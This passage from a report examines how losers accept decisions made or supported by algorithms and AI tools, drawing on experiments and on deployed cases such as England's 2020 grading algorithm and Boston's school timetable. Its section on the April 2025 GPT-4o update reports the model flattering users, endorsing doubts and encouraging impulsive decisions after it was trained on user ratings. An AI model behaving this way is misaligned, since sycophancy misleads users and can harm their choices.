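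Workers assigned their task by the algorithm were less satisfied with it and put in less effort than those assigned by a person, and there was weaker evidence that they made more mistakes. These results are closer to a measure of cooperation than any rating of fairness is. However, the differences Margalit and Raviv report are between everyone assigned by the algorithm and everyone assigned by a person, so they may reflect a general dislike of algorithmic bosses rather than a stronger reaction among the workers who lost.

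Abel also found that workers responded badly to evaluation by AI, which they considered less fair and transparent than evaluation by people. Neither performance pay nor an algorithm that explicitly applied human criteria offset the effect. Abel suggests that workers doubt that a machine can make subjective judgments. That would help explain why Esch and colleagues' students did not mind an AI, since the students had already ranked the topics and the AI did not have to judge them.

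None of these experiments set out to test how people react to losing to an algorithm repeatedly, though few people expect to be judged by one only once. Esch and colleagues excluded 186 students who had already taken part in another course. Chugunova and Luhan's players learned the results of six divisions in a row, so their ratings might show whether each loss to an algorithm is harder to accept than the last, but none of the hypotheses concerned this. Researchers could adapt Kern and colleagues' experiment with three mock referendums by telling some participants that an algorithm had made each decision, to see whether people who lose every time lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a human majority.

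## Experiments on AI tools meant to help losers accept a vote

An AI system can also support a vote without deciding anything. Researchers have built tools that interview participants, show them one another's views or explain why an option won, hoping to make the result easier for losers to accept. Citizens' assemblies run by people seem to have this effect on those who attend, but an assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and often has room for only 100 to 200 people. An AI tool could reach many more people for less money.

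### Hearing from the other side

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a tool designed to strengthen losers' consent. An AI with a synthetic voice interviews people for about 45 minutes about their lives, jobs and views on policy. A display then shows the interviewees as small figures on a chart. A language model places each figure by predicting from the interview how strongly that person supports a proposal. Its predictions put people on the correct side 82% of the time.

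Clicking on a figure opens a short biography and recordings of the person describing relevant experiences. Users have to open three profiles, of people with low, medium and high support for the proposal, and guess how each would vote. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the tool does not look for a statement that everyone could endorse.

The researchers recruited 181 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones. Ninety participants had taken the AI interview about a week earlier. After each vote, 42 of these 90 and 44 of the other 91 explored the display. Everyone else went straight to the result.

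Whichever way participants voted on the $30 wage, they read that the majority had voted the other way. Fulay and colleagues did this because people examine the fairness of a process most closely when they lose.

The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.71 would move an average participant above about 76% of those who had not seen the display. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.06, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time if the display had no effect).

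These figures describe people who had not taken the interview. The researchers also estimated how much the interview changed the display's effect, and adding the two estimates gives the effect on people who had taken it:

| What people reported | Display's effect without the interview | Display's effect after the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | 0.45 |
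| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Respect for other participants | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Seeing other participants as rational | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Only the difference in trust between the columns is statistically clear. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who did not see the display. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when they lost. This fits the argument in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. However, Fulay's team brought back people who had already done the interview and recruited newcomers for the other groups. People willing to return after a week may differ from newcomers in other ways, so comparing these groups is less reliable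 than comparing people who did and did not see the display.

Participants' policy views barely changed. They respected their opponents more and thought them more reasonable, but were no more curious about them and no more willing to talk to them. One told the researchers that knowing other people's backgrounds helped explain their views, "but I still disagree".

### From trust to compliance

Participants' answers about compliance show that the display fell far short of securing consent. On what appears to be a seven-point scale, it raised trust in the legitimacy of the votes by 1.47 points and willingness to abide by these particular decisions by 0.88 points, although the second result is uncertain once the researchers allow for having asked several similar questions. Agreement with the statement closest to losers' consent, that participants would adhere to decisions even if they disagreed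 with them, rose by only 0.14 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Esaiasson and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sweden, where a referendum improved people's opinion of a procedure much more than their willingness to accept its result. The American participants also had nothing to comply with. Nobody's wages depended on the vote, and the researchers measured attitudes in the same session, before anyone had lived with a decision.

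Because every participant lost the vote, the experiment cannot show whether the display narrows the gap in trust between winners and losers or raises trust just as much among winners. It is also unclear which part of the display worked. Participants without the display read the result and a brief justification but learned almost nothing about the other voters. One of them said a percentage would have made the result more believable. A simple chart of the votes might have produced some of the gain without any AI.

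Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, tested a much simpler aid. They showed 465 American workers on Mechanical Turk the results of a vote among 29 people on three brands of cereal. Each worker received a ranking of the brands and a bonus that depended on which brand won. The brand ranked first never won. Some workers also saw up to three reasons for the result, such as that the winner beat each rival head to head or had the fewest last-place votes. A program chose these reasons by checking which standards from voting theory the winner met best.

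The explanations closed 13% to 22% of the gap to a perfect score for both satisfaction and acceptance. Acceptance was measured by asking whether the winner was "rightfully elected". The explanations helped most when the worker's last choice had won. Explanations written by other people worked about as well, but only the program's clearly reduced the share of workers who thought another brand should have won.

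### Ten days of discussion in Germany

In a larger experiment at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, 1,552 people in Germany took part in a simulated citizens' assembly. They discussed either euthanasia or the sale of alcohol online for ten days, then settled the issue by majority vote. Billen and Bernhard-Rump report in *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers* that winners accepted the decision more than losers did, but the gap was narrower among people who thought the discussion had included diverse views.

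The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the discussion platform. *Supporting Online Discussions* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes these versions in what appears to be the same experiment, which had a final sample of 1,356. In one version, an AI suggested comments that opposed the participant's position and invited a reply. In another, it highlighted the three comments it scored highest for qualities such as giving reasons and being polite. Two more versions suggested or highlighted comments at random, and the fifth had neither feature.

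Participants who received opposing comments rated the diversity of views at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 5.74 on the plain platform. Those who received random suggestions rated it at 5.89, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Both kinds of suggestion led people to write about 13 comments each instead of 9. Highlighting good comments did not significantly change how people rated the discussion.

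The AI's limited accuracy may explain why it did little better than chance. The model that classified comments as for or against a proposal was right 74% of the time on test data. In an evenly divided discussion, about half of randomly chosen comments would oppose a participant's view, so the AI would raise that share only to about 74%.

The finding about the winner-loser gap is harder to interpret because perceived diversity was not randomly assigned. Losers who have accepted the result may remember the discussion as more open than those who resent it. Even if perceived diversity helps losers accept a result, the AI raised it by less than a third of a point on a seven-point scale, so the AI could have only a small effect on acceptance this way. Billen and Bernhard-Rump call the overall effects modest, and Behrendt and colleagues describe most of theirs as very small.

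### The objection about manufactured consent

All these tools try to change how people feel about a result without changing the result itself. Critics can object that this manufactures consent, and that an authority that can make losers content this way has less reason to give them anything.

In the earlier worked example, the majority has to give 2 more units a period to a group that always loses in order to keep it loyal. If a display of the winners' life stories made the group value cooperation that much, the group would comply without the concession.

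MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword", and the same concern applies to software that makes a procedure feel fair. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, warn against using AI for "post-rationalizing political outcomes", or finding reasons for decisions already made. They draw on Habermas's contrast between extracting loyalty from the public and letting the public develop reasons that officials cannot ignore. In their view, legitimacy requires informed consent, so people must be able to understand how a decision was made and contest it.

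Fulay and colleagues' experiment gives the critics some evidence, although it had a different purpose. The researchers invented the majority decisions and selected profiles to match them. Drawing on the same interviews, they showed supporters of the $30 wage a group whose average predicted support was 41%, and showed opponents a group whose average was 63%. Among interviewees with experiences relevant enough to feature, 23 seemed to strongly favour the $30 wage and only 5 to strongly oppose it. The display may therefore have helped persuade some people in the majority that they had fairly lost.

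The researchers had fixed the results, and in follow-up interviews one participant who had not seen the display described the process as "rigged". Another, who had seen it, wondered whether the percentages were real but felt reassured after hearing their own recording among the profiles. The recording was genuine, but it was not evidence that the researchers had chosen a representative crowd. The display also made people more confident that they understood how the decisions came about, even though the results were fixed.

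Honest explanations can be selective too. Suryanarayana and colleagues declared two different winners for each of two sets of ballots, and their program found true reasons in favour of each winner. The explanations helped most with winners that met every standard except having the most first-place votes. When a winner had only the most first-place votes in its favour, the explanations did not raise satisfaction and raised acceptance only slightly. Workers may already have found that kind of winner easy to accept.

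### The value of understanding opponents

Defenders of these tools can reply that understanding opponents is valuable even if it changes no decision, because people who lose a vote have to go on living and working with those who won. A loser who learns that the other side had reasons may feel less despised and may argue better next time. Some losers also distrust an honest vote, and a tool that shows them how people voted corrects that mistake. The display did not talk participants out of their opinions, and people can accept a result while still trying to change it. One participant felt obliged to respect the outcome but expected to be able to protest and write letters.

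Revel and Pénigaud support using AI to summarise people's considered opinions, as long as the summaries inform public debate rather than settle it. They think such tools could reveal common ground, help people reflect on their preferences and show when officials have framed a question badly.

This reply is more convincing when people use the tool before they vote. In the American experiment, participants heard from the other side only after voting, so nothing they learned could affect the result, and several later said they would have liked to vote again. The German participants talked first and could change their votes.

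The reply applies to winners as much as to losers. A persistent minority may gain more if the majority hears how a policy affects the minority than if the minority hears the majority's reasons, because only the majority can change the policy. The American experiment had no winners, so it could not test this.

Researchers could separate understanding from manufactured consent by measuring more than acceptance:

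| Test | If the tool improves understanding | If it manufactures consent |
|---|---|---|
| Show some people an honest count and others a rigged one | Trust rises only for the honest count | Trust rises for both |
| Quiz losers on the winners' reasons and on how the vote worked | Losers answer more questions correctly | Acceptance rises but scores do not |
| Offer an appeal when only some losers have good grounds for one | Fewer losers make groundless appeals | Fewer losers make well-founded appeals |
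| Tell losers how the tool chose what to show them | Acceptance lasts | Acceptance falls |
| Let winners use the tool and then revise the decision | Winners offer concessions | Only the losers give way |

A tool could do some of both, so the results may be mixed. The quiz is needed because people are poor judges of what they have learned. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, participants whom the AI interviewed reported learning more about the policy topics, although it had mainly asked about their own lives and opinions.

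Few losers would use the appeal unless it offered them something they wanted. Researchers could adapt the Swedish classroom experiments, in which students decided how to spend real money, by miscounting the votes in some classes and letting every class ask for a recount. If the display made students in the miscounted classes less likely to ask for one, it would be helping to protect a wrong result.

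## Deployed systems whose losers objected

The losers in most experiments have little at stake and nobody to protest to. Students in England, parents in Boston and users of ChatGPT had more at stake and someone to protest to, and each group saw a decision reversed within weeks. Only the ChatGPT update came close to rewarding a system for majority approval. Officials chose the aims of the other two systems, but those systems also left many people with a result they did not want.

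### Grades for exams that nobody sat

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised holding them with social distancing. According to Ofqual (2020), Education Secretary Gavin Williamson instead told it to standardise teachers' assessments so that grades did not rise excessively.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the algorithm worked. Teachers submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students. The algorithm used the school's past results in the subject and the current students' earlier exam results to predict how many of them would get each grade, then assigned the grades in order of rank. If it predicted one A* in a class of 20, only the top-ranked student got it, even if the teacher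 had recommended three. Classes of fewer than five kept their teachers' grades because the statistics were too weak, and slightly larger classes got a blend of the two.

Ofqual standardised the grades for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because teachers tend to be optimistic. Teachers' assessments would have raised the share of A-levels graded B or above from 51.1% to 65% in a year.

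Students received their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, nearly always by one grade, and raised about 2%, according to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020). Most students take several subjects, so the share of people affected was higher. In *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) found that 68% of 18-year-old candidates had at least one grade lowered. About 25,000 candidates, or 10.3%, lost three or more grades across their subjects.

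Most candidates therefore lost out. Yet the share of grades at A or A* rose from 25.2% in 2019 to 27.6%, so the year group as a whole did better than the previous one. Students were comparing their results with what they and their teachers thought they could achieve.

In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, gave an example that explains the anger. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students, but in a normal year 200 would have a bad day in the exam and get a B. The algorithm also had to produce about 200 Bs, so it assigned them using students' rank and their school's record, and the students who got them never had the chance to earn an A in the exam.

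### Whether the grades were biased

Many people believed that the algorithm had penalised poorer students. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, cited government figures for grades of C and above, in which the algorithm's grades differed from the teachers' by 10.42% for lower socioeconomic groups and 8.34% for higher ones. Private schools also benefited from the exemption for small classes.

Ofqual replied that standardisation had reduced private schools' advantage overall, and that strong students in disadvantaged areas did relatively better under it than under their teachers' grades. Noden and colleagues found no evidence that poorer students were more likely to lose three or more grades, after allowing for the school and the subjects. That adjustment removes differences between schools, which were a large part of the complaint. The algorithm graded students partly on how earlier students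 at their school had done, and Ofqual knew that this could hurt a bright student at a school with poor results.

### Support for the aims, anger at the results

Ofqual had consulted on its approach. 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of standardisation, and all the teaching unions supported it. This support collapsed when students saw their grades, and Ofqual concluded that people easily believe a policy is fair overall until it affects them individually.

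However, the respondents had not agreed to the finished algorithm. According to Robert Halfon's website, the committee had urged Ofqual in July to publish the model immediately, but Ofqual released the details only on results day. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) adds that regulators had mainly tested whether people accepted how grades were calculated, rather than the effect on individuals.

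Ofqual thinks a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students want a chance to affect their own fate in a fair test. This explanation suits Ofqual, which designed the algorithm, because it blames the policy, which Williamson chose. But Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and had to abandon theirs too. Students lacked control over their own results, which they could have had without a vote on the grading policy.

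Appeals were supposed to correct the worst errors. Schools would have had to submit these appeals while preparing to reopen, and university places depended on the outcome. Students could also sit exams in the autumn, but that was too late for many to start university that year. They protested instead, and lawyers threatened at least three court challenges, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *A-level results 2020* (2020). Scotland had already gone back to teachers' grades.

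Williamson told the Times on 15 August that there would be "no U-turn" (AOL, 2020). According to *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020), Ofqual published new rules for appeals based on mock exams that afternoon, Williamson phoned in the evening to object, and the board met at about ten o'clock that night. Ofqual decided the next day to abandon the algorithm's grades, and on 17 August it announced that students would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's (Taylor, 2020).

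Protest and pressure on an elected minister had won a reversal in four days. The reversal also created new losers. Ofqual warned that it would affect the next year's candidates, who had to compete for the same opportunities with people holding more generous grades.

### Boston's school timetable

Each of Boston's school buses serves several schools, so the schools start at different times. In 2017 the district asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help redesign the timetable. Officials wanted teenagers to start later, young children to get home before dark, and good start times to be shared more equally among racial groups, without spending more on buses.

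Parents and staff surveyed most often preferred a start between 8 and 8:30, but giving every school that slot would have been very expensive. The algorithm therefore optimised for the officials' goals instead of counting preferences. The figures below come from *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) and, for racial groups, WGBH (2017).

| Share of students | Old timetable | New timetable |
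|---|---|---|
| Secondary, starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | over 94% |
| Elementary, finishing after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary, starting before 8 a.m. | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary, starting before 8 a.m. | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary, starting before 8 a.m. | 27% | just under half |

The plan made early starts more equal among young children by making them more common in every group. Officials could cite another measure on which every group gained. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that, across all ages, about 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8 and 9 a.m. Previously, the highest share was 39%, among white students.

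The school committee approved the plan on 6 December 2017. It changed the start times of 84% of schools and moved 17 elementary schools by two hours or more. Some parents learned that their children's school day would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, which meant paying for more after-school care or changing their working hours. These losses were immediate and specific, while the main gain, more sleep for teenagers, was spread thinly across the city.

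About 200 opponents attended a meeting of the committee, and a petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, pledged to vote against the schools budget if the plan went ahead. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the plan because, he wrote in a letter, it had disrupted families more than the district intended (Dorchester Reporter, *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*).

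### Algorithm, timetable or consultation

Lynds reports that parents in Boston carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and that one told officials "We are not widgets". The district still kept the bus routes that the same researchers had designed by algorithm, which reduced the number of routes by about 50. This suggests that parents minded the new hours more than the use of an algorithm, much as participants in experiments on algorithmic deciders care more about the result than about who decided.

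Parents also complained that they had no say. The district had reached about 10,000 people through 17 meetings and other outreach, but it had not shown families how their own schedules would change. As in England, officials had asked people about principles before anyone could see who would lose.

In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018), Joi Ito describes having second thoughts about the protest. He had signed a newspaper article criticising the city, then met the algorithm's designers, who showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all of them were white, though white families made up about 15% of the school system. Ito thinks the plan was better for most people, and that the families who gained from it probably followed it less closely.

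The local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. It would therefore be too simple to say that a privileged minority defeated a fair plan. The timing and volume of a protest show how many people can organise quickly, which is a poor measure of how many would lose. When the plan failed, teenagers who would have gained from it kept starting school early.

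Two of the MIT researchers later worked on a similar problem in San Francisco, where they gave officials a spreadsheet tool to set their own priorities and compare thousands of workable timetables. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes how parents, school principals and others could use such tools to explore the trade-offs. According to UVA Darden, the city adopted new times in 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport, and a survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved.

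This is encouraging evidence for giving people a say before the decision, but San Francisco differed from Boston in other ways. A new state law required later starts, and students were learning from home during the pandemic, so many families had no current routine to disrupt. The tool also helped officials find a timetable that people disliked less. Most respondents approved of the timetable, but that does not show that the others accepted it.

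### A flattering update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

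An example with invented numbers shows how user ratings can lead a model to favour flattery over honesty. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one. At an optimisation strength of 1, and with both replies equally likely at the start, the model gives the honest reply 73% of the time. If user ratings then add 1.5 points to the flattering reply, the honest reply's share falls to 38%. Stronger optimisation would reduce it further.

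OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

This case is the closest of the three to a majority-approval objective, although ratings were only one of several rewards. The losers were not a clearly defined minority, because the same person could be both a satisfied rater and a loser. A user might enjoy hearing that a reckless plan was brilliant and suffer for it a month later. Others disliked the flattery from the start and posted mocking examples online. They objected to the model's behaviour rather than to its training, since few users knew how OpenAI had trained it.

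OpenAI began to undo the update on 27 April by giving the model new instructions, and started restoring the previous version the next day. It did this after watching how people used the update and reading their complaints, despite its own favourable test results. No appeal body or elected official was involved. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour in a model as a reason to block future launches, even when user tests look good.

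### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users who had relied on GPT-4o's warmth for company or creative work described the change as losing a friend. They complained on Reddit and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for paying customers.

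GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Its supporters campaigned again, but this time the company went ahead and removed it on 13 February 2026.

The 0.1% figure understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it themselves. Even so, 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users could be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also doesn't measure how much they cared. The removal took away something a few people used every day, though it changed nothing for most.

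These users objected to the result and to the lack of warning. In January OpenAI gave them two weeks' notice and pointed to new settings for a warmer tone in its later models. This met part of their complaint but did not give them the model they wanted. Switching to a competitor would not have helped, because none offered GPT-4o. The threat to cancel subscriptions put more pressure on OpenAI in August, when many customers were angry at once, than it did after most of them had moved to newer models.

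### Equal shares in Aarau

An algorithm can also be designed to leave fewer people with nothing. The Swiss city of Aarau used one in 2023, when residents decided how to spend 50,000 francs on local projects, and the result caused no comparable revolt.

Cities usually fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Suppose 100 voters have 10,000 francs to spend. Sixty of them support the same four projects, which cost 3,000 each, and the other 40 support two projects that cost 2,000 each. The usual method funds three of the majority's projects and none of the minority's.

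The Method of Equal Shares divides the budget equally among voters, giving each 100 francs in this example. A project can go ahead only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. The algorithm repeatedly picks the affordable project with the lowest cost relative to its support and charges its supporters for it. In the example, the 60 majority voters control 60% of the money instead of all of it. Every project costs its supporters 50 francs each, so the majority can pay for two projects and the 40 minority voters can also pay for two.

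Aarau's voters distributed ten points among at least three projects, and the algorithm split each funded project's cost among its supporters in proportion to the points they gave it. It funded 17 of the 33 projects. Funding projects in order of total points would have covered only seven. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras et al., 2025) found that residents preferred such proportional methods and considered them legitimate without needing a technical explanation.

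That finding is about residents in general and does not show how supporters of the 16 rejected projects felt. Few of them can have lost much, because the whole budget was a little over two francs per resident. People may also have accepted the result because more of them got something. If so, the method worked by improving the outcome rather than by making defeat easier to accept.

The method also produces losers. If the 60 voters in the example had wanted a single playground costing 9,000 francs, they could not have paid for it with their 6,000, despite being a majority. A group of five would have only 500 francs, enough for a bench but not a building. The method also works only for things that can be divided, so it could not be used to set a school's start time.

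### Losers who stay silent

The England, Boston and ChatGPT cases are a biased sample of systems that produce losers. They became well known because people objected loudly, which is easier when many people lose at once. Every A-level student in England got their results on the same morning and could see that others were angry too. Results day thus helped them coordinate, as a known election date does for the citizens in Fearon's model.

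A smaller group would probably have fared worse. Ofqual estimated that the problem of bright students at schools with poor results affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be roughly 1,400 of that year's A-level grades. If the algorithm had got only those grades wrong, the students would have been scattered across the country, with little hope of overturning the policy, and would have had to rely on appeals.

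People who do not object may accept a decision, or they may not know that they have lost. A reader misled by a post on X cannot tell that Community Notes held back an accurate correction. Others know but have no means to object, such as a parent who cannot leave work to attend a meeting. An authority could start to tell these groups apart by contacting a random sample of the people its system decided against, including those who never complained. It could ask whether they knew about the decision, whether they thought it acceptable, and what they would have had to do to challenge it.
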